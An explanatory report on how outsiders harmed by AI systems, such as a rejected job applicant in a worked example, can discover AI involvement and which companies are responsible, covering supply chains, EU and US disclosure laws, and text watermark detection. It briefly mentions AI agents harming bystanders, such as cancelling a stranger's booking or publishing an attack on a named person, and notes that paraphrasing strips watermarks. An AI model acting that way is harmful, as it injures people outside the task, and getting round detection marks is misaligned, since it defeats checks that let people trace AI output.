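# How People Harmed by an AI System They Did Not Choose Can Find Out It Was Involved and Who Is Responsible

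## Who stands between an outsider and the AI?

Employers, insurers, lenders and public offices use artificial intelligence (AI) to rank, score and sort people. More and more organisations also run AI agents, which are systems that act by themselves, for example by sending messages, publishing text or running code. Most of the people affected did not buy these systems and had no say in their use. When something goes wrong, the buyer can check the contract and write to the supplier. Someone outside the contract may not know that AI played a part, and several companies are usually involved in the system. That person has to find out what happened and whose system it was before they can get redress, which means having the harm stopped, corrected or compensated.

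An outsider is a person or organisation harmed by an AI system it neither bought nor chose to use. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar party, the "recipient", who is at the far end of the chain and is affected by the AI's action without taking part in it.

Outsiders start with different amounts of information. A job applicant or would-be tenant approached somebody and received a decision, so she has at least a name, a date and an answer. A bystander may have none of these. Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, mention a booking agent that cancels another passenger's travel. The agent's operator can hold a complete technical record of the cancellation while the passenger has no notice, no reference number and no way to get it corrected. Sometimes the bystander is a company. In *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026), a badly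 configured price-monitoring agent sends millions of queries an hour to another firm's service, and that firm can see the traffic but cannot tell whose account is behind it.

Shi and DiFranzo also reviewed 63 public documents about AI agents, 46 of them research papers, and noted which controls each one made clearly visible. Monitoring records appeared in 37 documents, but just one showed a way for a user or an affected person to challenge what the agent did. The count covers only public documents, so it may miss some companies' complaint routes, though a route that nobody outside the company can find is not much use to a bystander.

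### One CV and four companies

In an invented case that later sections also use, Nadia applies to a logistics company for a job as a warehouse planner. The employer is the operator, the company that puts the AI system to use. It rents hiring software from a vendor. The vendor has no AI model of its own, so it pays a model developer for access to a large language model, a system that reads and writes text. The vendor also stores its files with a cloud company, called a cloud subprocessor, which therefore stores data indirectly for the employer. These four companies form the supply chain behind one output, the score on Nadia's CV.

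Nadia uploads the CV on a page that the vendor runs under the employer's logo. The vendor's software extracts the text, stores it on the cloud company's servers, and combines it with the job description, the employer's criteria and standing instructions that the vendor's engineers wrote. It then sends all of this to the model developer, whose model returns a score of 54 out of 100 and a two-sentence explanation. The employer has set the cut-off at 60, so Nadia's application goes into a folder that no recruiter opens. Two days later, the vendor's software sends a rejection in the employer's name.

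| | Controls | Knows | Could find in its records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer | Choice of vendor, criteria, cut-off | The job, the ranked list, whom it hired | Score, date, rejection, perhaps the cut-off on that day |
| Vendor | Text extraction, standing instructions, choice of model | How its software builds the request; little about the job itself | CV text, full request, the model's reply, software version |
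| Model developer | The model, its built-in instructions, its updates | The model's general weaknesses; little about this use | Perhaps the request and reply, under the vendor's account |
| Cloud subprocessor | Servers, backups, access | That the vendor stores files there | Times of access, file sizes |
| Nadia | Her CV, and whether to complain | That she applied and failed | One e-mail |

Real chains vary a good deal. *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains* (Brown, 2023) distinguishes systems that an organisation builds in-house from those that call another company's model over the internet and those that a supplier builds for one customer. In an in-house system, the employer and the vendor are the same company, so Nadia would have fewer companies to contact. Chains can also be longer than hers. According to *AI Trust OS* (2026), a single request may pass through an application server,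 two different models, a database and a logging platform, each run by a different company and possibly in a different country.

The records may also be thinner than the table suggests. Sharma and Molamohammadi (2026), in *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution*, warn that vendors may not keep old versions of a model and that employers may not log their settings. Without the cut-off from the day of the decision, nobody can say whether Nadia's 54 would have passed a week earlier. Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems, which include hiring software, to build in automatic logging, but that is separate from giving Nadia a copy of the logs. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the logging as a way for regulators to verify how a system operated.

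Nadia probably sees very little of the hiring process. One applicant in *Expecting Too Much, Getting Too Little* (2026), a study of AI-run job interviews, received an e-mail beforehand that mentioned only a "standard interview procedure" and didn't explain how the system worked or what it would assess. The job seekers in *AI-Mediated Hiring and the Job Search of Blind and Low-Vision Individuals* (2026) described what they took to be instant, invisible rejections by AI. They inferred this mostly from the speed of the rejections, but a simple yes-or-no question on the form can also lead to a fast rejection. Their suspicion is still reasonable. *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (2026) cites a 2021 survey of executives in the United States, the United Kingdom and Germany: among those whose companies had recruitment software, more than 90% used it to filter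 or rank applicants. Not all such filtering involves AI, so Nadia can infer that software probably sorted her application, but not what kind of software it was.

### The legal names for the same companies

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the controller decides why and how to use personal data, and the processor handles the data on the controller's behalf. In an example from *The European Union general data protection regulation* (2025), company Y surveys company X's customers on X's instructions, so X is the controller and Y is the processor. By the same logic, Nadia's employer is normally the controller and the vendor is its processor. The vendor needs the employer's authorisation before it brings in further processors, such as the cloud company, and it stays fully liable to the employer for what they do. The authorisation can be general, but the vendor must then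 tell the employer about any processor it plans to add or replace, and the employer may object, as *NLP-based Automated Compliance Checking of Data Processing Agreements against GDPR* (2022) sets out.

So in principle the employer can list every company that handles the CV. The contract should state what types of personal data the processor will handle, and the processor should pass that information to the next company in the chain. But *Getting Critical* (2022) found that cloud contracts usually follow the cloud company's standard terms and refer to whatever the customer chooses to upload. If Nadia wrote to the cloud company, it could truthfully reply that it doesn't know who she is.

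These roles depend on the activity, so one company can hold several. If the vendor scores Nadia's CV for the employer, it acts as a processor. If it then uses the CV to improve its own product, it is deciding on a purpose of its own and looks like a controller for that part. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) advises buyers to settle in the contract whether an AI supplier is a processor or an independent controller, so the answer is evidently not obvious in advance. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, studied pymetrics, a firm that screened applicants through online games. It stored each applicant's results and used them again if the person applied to any other pymetrics client within 330 days. They do not discuss data protection roles, but a store that serves many employers is hard to describe as work on one employer's instructions.

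AI laws use other names for the same companies. In the EU's AI Act, the "provider" is the company that develops the system and the "deployer" is the organisation that uses it. Reed and colleagues find this unhelpful and reserve "deployer" for the firm in the middle that adapts a model, so the word's meaning varies between texts. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) uses "developer" and "deployer". The governor signed it on 14 May 2026 and its main duties start on 1 January 2027, according to the General Assembly's official summary, *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). The bill replaces a 2024 act that much of the literature still describes.

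| In the example | EU AI Act | Colorado | GDPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nadia | Affected person | Consumer, a term that includes job applicants | Data subject |
| Employer (operator) | Deployer | Deployer | Usually controller |
| Vendor | Usually provider | Developer | Usually processor, sometimes controller |
| Model developer | Provider of a general-purpose model | Developer only under conditions | Usually a further processor |
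| Cloud subprocessor | No role of its own for storage | Outside the act for storage and web hosting | Further processor |

Under the Colorado act, a company that makes a component, like Nadia's model developer, counts as a developer if it designs, markets or contracts that component for use in such decision systems. It does not count if someone else builds the component in without its actual knowledge. The act could therefore cover the developer of a general-purpose language model when one vendor uses the model but not when another does. A company's own conduct can also change its role. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) notes that under the AI Act, a company further down the chain that substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its provider. An employer that reworks the vendor's software heavily enough could therefore be both deployer and provider.

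### How responsibility gets lost

*Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) sorts the participants in AI supply chains into six roles: infrastructure providers, data providers, model providers, intermediaries, user-facing companies, and users and consumers. Nadia's cloud company is an infrastructure provider and her vendor is a user-facing company. Nadia herself fits the scheme badly, because the last role covers everyone who engages with AI "consciously or passively". In the paper's health-care case, hospitals and patients share a single group, even though a hospital can cancel its contract and a patient, like Nadia, has no contract to cancel.

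The hypothetical health-care case shows how a cause can go undetected. A company updates the speech-to-text model that doctors use for dictation. The model improves overall but gets worse at a few medical terms when doctors with certain accents say them. The errors enter the electronic health record, which another company's model uses to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. That model starts to underestimate the risk for some patients. Doctors respond later than they should, and several hospitals drop the sepsis product. Its maker may not know that the speech-to-text company exists, and the speech-to-text company may not know that its update caused the problem.

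Each company in this story sees only its own part, and none conceals anything. Reed and colleagues describe how knowledge is split among such companies. Model developers know their models' limitations but not how the models will eventually be used. The companies that adapt a model shape it for the setting where harm occurs, but they often have less technical skill than its developer. The organisation that finally uses the system knows that use best, but may never hear of faults that companies earlier in the chain found. Commercial secrecy prevents some of this knowledge from being shared. No one has noticed some of the risks, and others arise only when two companies' products are combined.

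Hidden instructions add to the problem. A system prompt is text that a language model receives before the user's message and gives priority over it. The model developer can write one and the vendor can add another, and each normally sees only its own. *Position is Power* (Neumann, Zafar and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the placement of information matters by mentioning each of 50 demographic groups to six commercial models, either in the system prompt or in the user's message. All six models wrote more biased descriptions when the group was mentioned in the system prompt, and the gap was wider for larger models. In 40 scenarios where the models ranked groups for a scarce resource, using the system prompt could also move the rankings further from the baseline. These models are now old, and newer ones may behave differently, but whichever model is used, each company still normally sees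 only its own instructions. If Nadia's vendor has written "favour candidates without career breaks" into the system prompt, the employer may never learn of it.

Sharma and Molamohammadi examine what this means for hiring, using a structured literature review and three sets of AI rules. Their main point is that parts that look harmless separately can discriminate together. In Nadia's case, the extraction software might drop the line about her evening diploma, the model might then mark her down slightly for a gap in her education, and the employer's cut-off would turn that into a rejection. Testing any one part would find nothing. Someone who does find a pattern in the rejections still can't tell which part produced it. The employer usually has the legal duty to fix the problem, but neither it nor the vendor can change the other's settings or software.

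Hopkins and colleagues expect that the downstream company will then blame an upstream change, the upstream company will blame the way its customer integrated the product, and the harmed person will go from one support desk to the next. Contracts between the companies may settle who bears the loss, but Nadia never sees them.

Sharma and Molamohammadi go further and argue that no single actor could audit the whole system even if everyone cooperated. That seems too strong, because they reviewed texts and did not try to reconstruct a decision. If all four companies gave the same examiner their records for one afternoon, that examiner could probably rebuild most of what happened to Nadia's CV, provided the records exist. The harder problem is that no one has a reason to assemble the records unless forced to.

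### What the chain looks like in data

The pymetrics study is some evidence that reconstruction can work. Bommasani and colleagues obtained 4,197,168 applications from about 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, dating from December 2018 to December 2022, under an agreement that gave the vendor no veto over the research. The employer picked at least 50 of its current staff as examples of success. The vendor trained a classifier to distinguish their game results from those of random people in its database, then used it to decide whether to recommend each applicant. It turned down 41.8% of applications on average, and a human was unlikely to consider those any further. Since the same game results always gave the same score, the researchers could run applicants through every model, including models for jobs they had never applied for. Nadia's examiner would have a harder time,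 because a language model can give a different score on a second run and its developer may have retired that version.

One vendor supplied the recommendations for many employers, although to the applicant they look like each employer's separate judgment. Forty-two of the vendor's models served more than one company, so a rejection at one company automatically meant a rejection at another. Among people who applied to ten positions, 4% got a negative recommendation for all ten, which is more than would be expected if the decisions were independent. An applicant would need to submit 25 applications to bring the risk of rejection everywhere below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions were independent.

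The study also found that, across all applications combined, every racial group's selection rate was at least four-fifths of the highest group's, which meets the US rule of thumb for adverse impact. But when positions were examined separately, 10.62% of those with enough data showed adverse impact against Black applicants, and about a quarter of Black applicants' applications went to those positions. A vendor can therefore truthfully report no adverse impact overall while one employer's opening fails the test. The data come from a single vendor that used games, and from before language models spread through hiring, so the percentages should not be applied to CV screening today.

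In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) tried to map the wider industry's whole network from public documents. They started with 36 model developers, ran Google searches on each for every month from November 2022, and had a language model extract every business relationship from more than 13,000 pages. After filtering, they had 4,520 organisations and 37,472 links. They checked 50 extracted relationships by hand: 45 were right on every point, four had sources that the team could no longer check, and one had the wrong status. The best-connected 10% of companies hold about 80% of the ties between companies. Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA, OpenAI and Anthropic dominate the rankings. Firms often appear in several roles, as OpenAI does by being a research lab, a model provider and the operator of a chatbot.

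Nadia could use this map only if she were lucky. It covers the large model developers best and leaves out private deals, so a mid-sized hiring vendor and its logistics client would probably not be there. About 80% of the links rest on a single document. Even a complete map would show only that the vendor buys from the model developer, not which model version processed her CV on a given day, or with which settings.

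### What an outsider can ask for

Hopkins and colleagues distinguish four responses to harm. Recourse stops it, repair puts the person back where she was, reparation compensates her, and prevention keeps the harm from happening. (In machine-learning research, "recourse" often has the narrower meaning of steps a person can take to reverse a decision about her.) For Nadia, recourse would be the employer setting her score aside, and repair would be a recruiter reading her application while the job is still open. Once someone else has the job, reparation may be all that is left. Prevention, such as a fix to the vendor's extraction software, helps later applicants. Companies may well prefer to offer prevention because it doesn't commit them to doing anything for the person who complained. *What Comes After Harm?* (2025) rightly insists that changes to a system cannot replace direct redress to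 those it harmed.

Hopkins and colleagues argue that none of this will happen unless a remedy is possible and the companies that have to act either agree to it or are forced to. Market structure affects both conditions. A firm that owns the whole chain can find and fix a fault internally, but has little incentive to admit it. Where many small firms compete, a dissatisfied employer can switch vendors, but the new vendor may rely on the same faulty model. In this part of their work, they reason from simplified markets, without data on actual cases.

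An outsider has to recognise the harm before any of the four responses can follow, which makes five steps. The first is awareness, or learning that AI played a part at all. The second is identification, or naming the operator, the vendor and, where it matters, the companies behind them. Third, a complaint has to reach someone with the power to act on it. The employer, a regulator or a court then has to decide on the complaint, and only after that can there be a remedy. The steps do not always come in this order. A company under a flood of queries may recognise an AI agent at once and stay stuck on identification, and a regulator may need a complaint before it can find out who the vendor is. Each step also depends on something from the one before. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) observes that an applicant who learns only that an opaque system rejected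 her has nothing to challenge. Nadia has only one e-mail and a suspicion, so she has not yet completed the first step.

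## Who must tell people that AI was used?

Several laws in the European Union and the United States require someone to tell people like Nadia that AI was used. They usually require notice, meaning a statement that affected people get without asking for it. Whether these laws help Nadia depends on where she applied, when she applied (much of this law only starts to apply in 2027), and what the notice must say. A line on a careers page about the company's use of AI might confirm her suspicion, but it wouldn't help her find the vendor.

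### The European Union

Article 50 of the AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. Its first paragraph requires providers of systems meant to deal directly with people, such as chatbots, to design them so that people learn they are dealing with AI no later than the start of the interaction, unless this is obvious. In the hiring example, that duty would fall on the vendor. But Nadia never communicated with the model that scored her, so it would be hard to argue that she dealt with it directly. If the vendor's software had interviewed her by chat, she would have had a right to know that it was AI, but the vendor still wouldn't have had to give its own name.

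Article 50 also requires an organisation that uses AI to recognise emotions or to sort people by biometric features to inform the people exposed to it. An organisation that publishes a deepfake must disclose that the content is artificial. A similar rule covers AI-written text that informs the public on matters of public interest, unless a human has reviewed it and somebody takes editorial responsibility. Providers must also mark AI-generated content so that software can detect it. For systems already on the market before August, this marking duty began only on 2 December 2026, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a summary by the Slovenian communications regulator AKOS. The European Commission has published guidelines on Article 50, according to Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI*.

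Article 26(11) fits Nadia's case much better. When a high-risk system makes decisions about people, or helps to make them, the deployer must tell those people that they are subject to it. This is a low bar, since the system only has to help with the decision. The duty covers the uses in the act's Annex III, including filtering job applications, evaluating candidates, credit scoring and decisions on public benefits. The article doesn't set a time for the notice or require it to name the vendor. Under one of the act's recitals, which guide interpretation but aren't binding, deployers should also state the system's purpose and mention the right to an explanation under Article 86.

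Nadia's employer doesn't have to do any of this yet. The duty was supposed to start in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the rules for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027. Even then, Article 111 exempts most high-risk systems already on the market when the rules begin, unless their design changes significantly. Hiring software changes often, so a product may not stay exempt for long, but an applicant has no way of knowing whether the software used on her application is exempt.

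For now she has to rely on the GDPR, which has applied since 2018 and doesn't mention AI. Under Article 13, a controller that collects data from a person must tell her at that moment who it is, why it wants the data and who will receive it. So the upload page should have linked to a privacy notice from the employer. The vendor is a recipient, but the employer doesn't have to name it and may instead list a category of recipients, such as "recruitment software providers".

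Only one item in Article 13 concerns automation. A controller that makes decisions solely by automated means, with legal or similarly significant effects, must disclose this and give "meaningful information about the logic involved". Nadia's rejection looks like such a decision, since no recruiter opened the folder. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if the company that receives the score draws strongly on it. This makes it harder for the employer to reply that a person chose the cut-off, or that any recruiter could have looked. But if a recruiter reads every CV with the score next to it, the employer can more plausibly say that a human decided, and then Article 13 doesn't clearly require it to mention the software.

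Article 14 covers data from other sources. If the vendor's software had added Nadia's social media profile to her file, the employer would have had to tell her within a month and disclose where the data came from, unless this took disproportionate effort. Both articles apply to each controller separately, so a vendor that counts as a controller because it uses CVs to improve its own product must notify applicants in its own name. That notice may be the only one EU law requires that would tell Nadia the vendor's name without her asking, and whether she gets it depends on the vendor accepting that it is a controller.

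### Colorado's two notices

Colorado's Senate Bill 26-189, which takes effect in January 2027, requires organisations to give people a clear and conspicuous notice before using "automated decision-making technology" to "materially influence" a consequential decision about them. Consequential decisions are those about a person's access to jobs, education, housing, credit, insurance, health care or essential public services. Under the text that the Colorado General Assembly passed, the notice can be a prominent public posting or a link close to where the person deals with the organisation. For example, an employer could put the same one-sentence notice under the upload button for every job applicant.

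If the decision goes against the applicant, the employer must send her a second notice within 30 days. The notice must describe the decision and the technology's part in it, and explain how she can correct wrong data and seek human review. It must also tell her how to request the system's name, version number and developer, and the types and sources of personal data it used. So Nadia would learn the vendor's name only if she asked and the vendor had given the employer the necessary information. The employer may withhold trade secrets but must tell her that it is doing so.

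The act leaves the details to the attorney general, who heads the state's Department of Law. The Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), a draft from August, would make the second notice much more informative. The employer would have to give its principal reasons with some precision, and citing "internal standards or policies" would not be enough. If the reason was a score, the employer would have to tell the applicant the score and which personal data produced it. Nadia's notice would then include her score of 54 out of 100, and probably the cut-off of 60, because the draft also requires employers to disclose any factor that led to automatic denial. A link in the notice would have to lead directly to a page with the system's name, version and developer. An employer that can't explain how the software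 influenced the decision would be in breach.

That last rule could be hard to meet with a language model. The model also generated the explanation that came with Nadia's score of 54, and that explanation may not describe what produced the score.

The draft also sets duties for "midstream developers", companies that build someone else's covered technology into their own products. Its example is a firm that sells an application based on other companies' language models. Such a firm would have to collect the model developer's documentation and make it available to its customers. Nadia's employer might therefore learn whose model scored her. It is less clear whether Nadia would, because "the developer" of the hiring system most naturally means the vendor rather than the model's developer.

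It isn't certain who has to write to her, since the vendor runs the software and sends the rejection. The Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) acknowledges that the act has no explicit rule for deployers that rely on technology a vendor operates. The department asked the public who should be responsible when a staffing agency runs the system and an employer relies on the result. It scheduled a hearing for 26 October 2026, and the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* promised a revised draft before then, so the rules' final wording may differ. Byte Back (2026), a law firm's blog, says the act's duties start on 1 January whether or not the rules are ready.

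If Nadia received no notice, she could not sue over it, because only the attorney general can enforce these duties. If a company can still fix a violation, the attorney general must give it 60 days to do so, unless it acted knowingly or repeatedly. This requirement ends in 2030. For the 2026–27 fiscal year, the legislature gave the department $46,190 for this work, assuming it would need 0.4 of a full-time post. That is very little for a law that covers most large employers, landlords and lenders in the state, so the law will depend heavily on companies complying voluntarily.

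A lawsuit could still delay the new act, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warned in May. Elon Musk's xAI sued in April 2026 to stop the 2024 act, and the US Department of Justice joined on its side. Epstein Becker Green's *Workplace AI Regulation in 2026* (2026) reports that, as of about the start of September, the court had frozen enforcement of the 2024 act and paused the case, and that xAI could file an amended complaint and ask for an injunction within 28 days after Colorado adopts its final rules. xAI had argued that a duty to prevent "differential treatment or impact" compels speech. The new act has no such duty, so the company would need some new arguments, but a rule that forces employers to explain themselves could also be challenged on free-speech grounds.

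### Other American states

California's privacy agency finalised its rules on automated decisions in 2025, and businesses must comply from 1 January 2027. A business must give notice before it uses the technology for a significant decision such as hiring. The notice must explain the purpose and how the technology works, and offer a way to opt out unless an exception applies. It does not have to name the vendor. According to Byte Back, the rules cover only technology that wholly or substantially replaces human decision-making. They would cover Nadia's rejection because nobody looked at her application. They would not apply if a recruiter had understood the score, considered other information and had the authority to ignore the score.

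Since January 2026, Illinois has required employers to inform applicants and employees when they use AI in decisions on hiring, firing, discipline and some other matters. What the notice must include is unsettled. In May the state's human rights department proposed that the notice identify the product and its developer, but it withdrew the proposal on 2 June and cancelled the hearing. The law firm Epstein Becker Green still recommends the withdrawn text to employers as the best available guide, but applicants cannot insist that employers follow it.

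Connecticut will go further than Illinois from October 2027. An employer whose decision software interacts directly with applicants or employees will have to tell them the product's trade name, its purpose, the categories of data involved and the employer's contact details. Nadia could use the trade name to find the vendor quickly, but the requirement that the software interact with her directly would again be an obstacle.

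### The consumer-report route

The Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 is the American law most likely to give a rejected applicant the vendor's name. It applies whether or not anyone used AI, and it regulates consumer reporting agencies, which are companies that assemble or evaluate information about people to supply reports on them to others. An employer that wants such a report must tell the applicant in a separate document and get her written permission. Before rejecting her because of the report, the employer must give her a copy and a summary of her rights. After the rejection, it must send an adverse-action notice that gives the agency's name, address and telephone number and explains that she can get a free copy of the report and dispute errors.

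If the act covered Nadia's vendor, she would have known about the report before her rejection was final, while a recruiter could still have read her application. In *Kistler v. Eightfold AI*, two Californian job applicants, Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik, argue that the act covers one such vendor, Eightfold. Its hiring platform gives employers a "Match Score" from 0 to 5 for each applicant. The plaintiffs allege that Eightfold secretly gathered social media profiles, location data and records of internet activity to produce the score. According to Akin Gump's *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use* (2026), the platform also gives applicants labels such as "team player" or "introvert" before a human sees the application.

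This theory helps the plaintiffs because they don't have to prove discrimination, only that Eightfold supplied consumer reports without following the required steps. The statute's broad definition of a consumer report also helps them. It covers much more than credit histories, as Fisher Phillips' *Job Applicants Sue AI Screening Company for FCRA Violations* explains. In 2024 the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau also said in guidance that the act covers algorithmic employment scores. It withdrew that guidance in 2025, but the withdrawal didn't change the statute.

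Eightfold replies that it is a software company. In its July brief, it denied compiling dossiers from third-party sources or selling reports, according to MLex's *Eightfold AI files reply in support of dismissing US privacy case* (2026). It has also said that it works only with data that candidates share intentionally or that its customers provide. TechTarget's opinion piece *The legal mistake courts should avoid in Eightfold AI lawsuit* (2026) supports the company on policy grounds, arguing that legislatures can write new rules for AI tools and that courts should not stretch an old statute to fill the gap.

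Eightfold's answer is stronger for a tool like the one that scored Nadia than for the tool in the complaint. A company that collects outside information on applicants and turns it into a rating for employers does something close to what the 1970 act was written to regulate. A vendor that scores only the CV an applicant submitted looks more like part of the employer's own office. But the act might still apply to that vendor, because it covers companies that "evaluate" information as well as those that assemble it.

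The plaintiffs filed the case in a California state court on 20 January 2026, and Eightfold moved it to federal court. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers heard argument on the company's motion to dismiss on 4 August and had not ruled by about the start of September. A judge deciding such a motion normally assumes the plaintiffs' factual allegations are true, so a ruling for them would let the case continue without deciding what data Eightfold collected.

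| Duty | Who owes it | To whom | When | Vendor's name? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 50(1), since August 2026 | Provider | People who deal directly with the system | By the first interaction | No |
| AI Act, Article 26(11), from December 2027 | Deployer | People subject to Annex III systems | No time set | No |
| GDPR, Articles 13 and 14 | Controller | People whose data it uses | At collection, or within a month for data from elsewhere | A category is enough |
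| Colorado, before use, from January 2027 | Deployer | People facing a covered decision | Before use, by public posting if it likes | No |
| Colorado, after an adverse outcome | Deployer | The person who lost out | Within 30 days | On request |
| California, from January 2027 | Business using the system | People facing a significant decision | Before use | No |
| Illinois, since January 2026 | Employer | Applicants and employees | When it uses AI for the decision | Unsettled |
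| Connecticut, from October 2027 | Employer | People who interact directly with the tool | When they deal with the tool | Product's trade name |
| Fair Credit Reporting Act | Employer or other user of a report | The subject of the report | For jobs, before and after rejection | Yes, if the vendor is a reporting agency |

### Who decides whether the duty applies?

Nearly all these duties have a threshold, and the organisation that would have to send the notice is the first to judge whether the threshold has been met. In Colorado, the duty applies only if the system's output is more than a "de minimis", or negligible, factor and affects the outcome. The Colorado Department of Law asked for comments on two readings of "de minimis". Under one, a factor is negligible only if its impact was "trifling, trivial, or incidental". Under the other, a factor is negligible if it wasn't substantial, so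 an output can fall below the threshold because other information mattered much more.

The choice makes no difference for Nadia. The score alone put her in the unread folder, and both versions presume material influence when a score screens what the decision-maker sees and the outcome matches the score. It would matter if a recruiter had seen the 54, read her CV for a minute and then rejected her. Under the stricter version, the employer would have trouble avoiding the notice requirements, because the recruiter saw the score before deciding and agreed with it. Under the looser one, the employer could argue that the recruiter knew the job, reviewed the CV as substantial separate information and was free to decide otherwise. If the regulator agreed, Nadia would have had no right to either notice. The choice will determine whether some of the most common recruiting tools fall under the law,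 according to Fisher Phillips' *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI-Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions*.

A recruiter's one-minute look at a CV is weak evidence of independent judgment, particularly if the recruiter has already seen a low score. The looser version gives employers a reason to arrange a review that only looks independent, and the applicant can't check how it was done. If she gets no letter after 30 days, she also can't tell whether the employer used no AI, judged the AI unimportant, or broke the law.

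Other exclusions have the same effect. Colorado excludes tools used solely to summarise, organise or route information for human review, but a summary can determine the outcome. If the vendor's software had summarised Nadia's CV without scoring it and had omitted her evening diploma, a recruiter might have rejected her for lacking a qualification she has. The act's employment rules cover only work that creates or may create an employer-employee relationship, which seems to exclude most freelancers. Many insurers and health-care organisations follow separate rules.

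### Do notices do any good?

Companies object that notices cost money and that nobody reads them. The objection about cost has merit, at least under Colorado's draft rules. Seyfarth's *Colorado Releases Proposed Rules for Its AI and Chatbot Safety Laws* (2026) warned clients that the rules create more operational work than the statutes suggest. An employer with both an e-mail and a postal address for an applicant would have to send notices through two channels. It would also have to know which version of the software was running and name every source of personal data, including the broker's own source for any data that came from a broker.

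On the other hand, Colorado's new act keeps the notices but drops heavier duties, such as the risk-management programmes and yearly impact assessments that the 2024 act would have required. Employers can also combine notices. In one of the draft's examples, an employer uses a consumer report to help select 10 of 87 applicants for interview. It can add the Colorado information to the adverse-action notices that it must already send to the other 77. Much of the cost comes from finding out what the software does. An employer that has never asked its vendor where the data come from will find the notice expensive to write, but it probably couldn't have answered a complaint without that information either.

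The point that people don't read notices is right for notices given before AI is used. Someone filling in her tenth job application of the week has little reason to open a link about automated technology, and usually has no alternative if she dislikes what she finds. Employers have good reason to post the same vague sentence everywhere, since posting it takes almost no effort and leaving it out is risky. Once every careers page has that sentence, Nadia can't learn anything from it about her own rejection.

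A letter after a rejection, by contrast, arrives when the applicant wants to know what happened and can use the information. It can help even if few people read it, because one applicant who takes it to a lawyer or a journalist may expose a fault that affected hundreds of others. There is no experience with Colorado's version yet. From January 2028 the attorney general must report each year how many enforcement actions the office brought and how many grace periods it offered, but need not report how many applicants asked for the name of a system.

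### Bystanders

These rules mostly don't cover people who never applied for anything. If someone else's AI booking agent cancels a passenger's trip, Article 50(1) doesn't require anyone to tell him AI was involved, because the agent dealt only with the airline's website. Colorado's covered decisions don't include flight cancellations, and there is no consumer report to trigger a notice. If an agent publishes an attack on a named person, EU law may require an AI label for readers, but nobody has to notify the person attacked.

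An agent that e-mails a stranger comes closer to requiring disclosure, because it interacts with a person. If the agent was meant to interact with people, its provider should have designed it to disclose that it is AI. The provider could argue that it built the agent to write code and that the user chose to use it for something else. Even a proper disclosure would not include the operator's name.

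In theory, the GDPR helps some bystanders. An organisation whose agent handles the passenger's name and booking may be a controller with a duty to inform him under Article 14. But it would have to realise that its agent had affected him, and the regulation does not cover individuals who run agents for purely personal purposes. The GDPR protects only natural persons, so it does not require anyone to notify companies. The firm that receives millions of automated queries an hour will have to work out from the traffic that an AI agent is sending them.

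## Can AI use be detected without being told?

People who aren't told whether AI was used have to judge from what they can see. An article, a picture or an e-mail may carry traces of the model that produced it, but a decision leaves very little to examine. Nadia received a rejection by e-mail, and the e-mail is weak evidence of how the decision was made. A language model may have written it after a recruiter rejected her, or the software may have scored her CV and then sent a template that somebody in the personnel department wrote ten years ago.

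### Watermarks in text

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens and picks one partly at random. A statistical watermark replaces the source of that randomness. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) gives the example of a sentence about cold weather that could continue with "overcast" or "grey". With the watermark, a secret key and the preceding few words determine the choice, instead of a random number. Readers don't notice because either word fits. Someone with the key can later check how often the words in a passage match the choices the key would produce. In a short passage the matches could be luck, but over several hundred words that becomes unlikely.

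Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, uses a version of SynthID-Text, a watermarking method from Google DeepMind that Google has used in its Gemini products since 2024. *Watermarks Without Verification* (Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday, 2026) explains how the method works. The model draws several candidate tokens, a key assigns each a number, and a knockout tournament compares the candidates, with the higher number winning each match. The detector recalculates those numbers for every token in a text and averages them. The average should be higher in watermarked text.

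The method needs a long passage in which many different words would have worked. Nemecek and colleagues tested it on two open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. They generated answers to 500 prompts and set the detector to wrongly flag 1% of unmarked text. It caught 39% of marked passages that were 200 tokens long, which is longer than many rejection e-mails, and 56% to 59% of those that were 400 tokens long. On computer code, where a different token often breaks the program, it did little better than chance. Commercial detectors may do better, since the test used a simple one and no company has published how its own is calibrated.

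Marked text can remain easy to detect after light editing. *ByteMark* (2026) deleted about 15% of the words in marked texts, or inserted random tokens amounting to 15%, and SynthID-Text still scored above 0.998 on a scale where 1 means perfect separation from human text and 0.5 means chance. Nemecek and colleagues measured only 0.78 and 0.82 on unedited prose. This gap may come more from the texts than from the detectors, because the models in *ByteMark* were continuing passages of web text, which probably left them freer in their choice of words than models answering questions.

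Rewriting a whole text can remove its watermark. In *AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness* (2026), a study of watermarks as court evidence, the SynthID detector recognised about 20% of marked texts before paraphrasing. After software paraphrased the 59 texts it had recognised, 58 no longer passed. The detector also wrongly flagged 5.4% of unmarked texts, including a standard typing-test sentence. Translating a text with another tool also removes the watermark, but a translation produced by Claude carries Claude's watermark because Claude generated every word.

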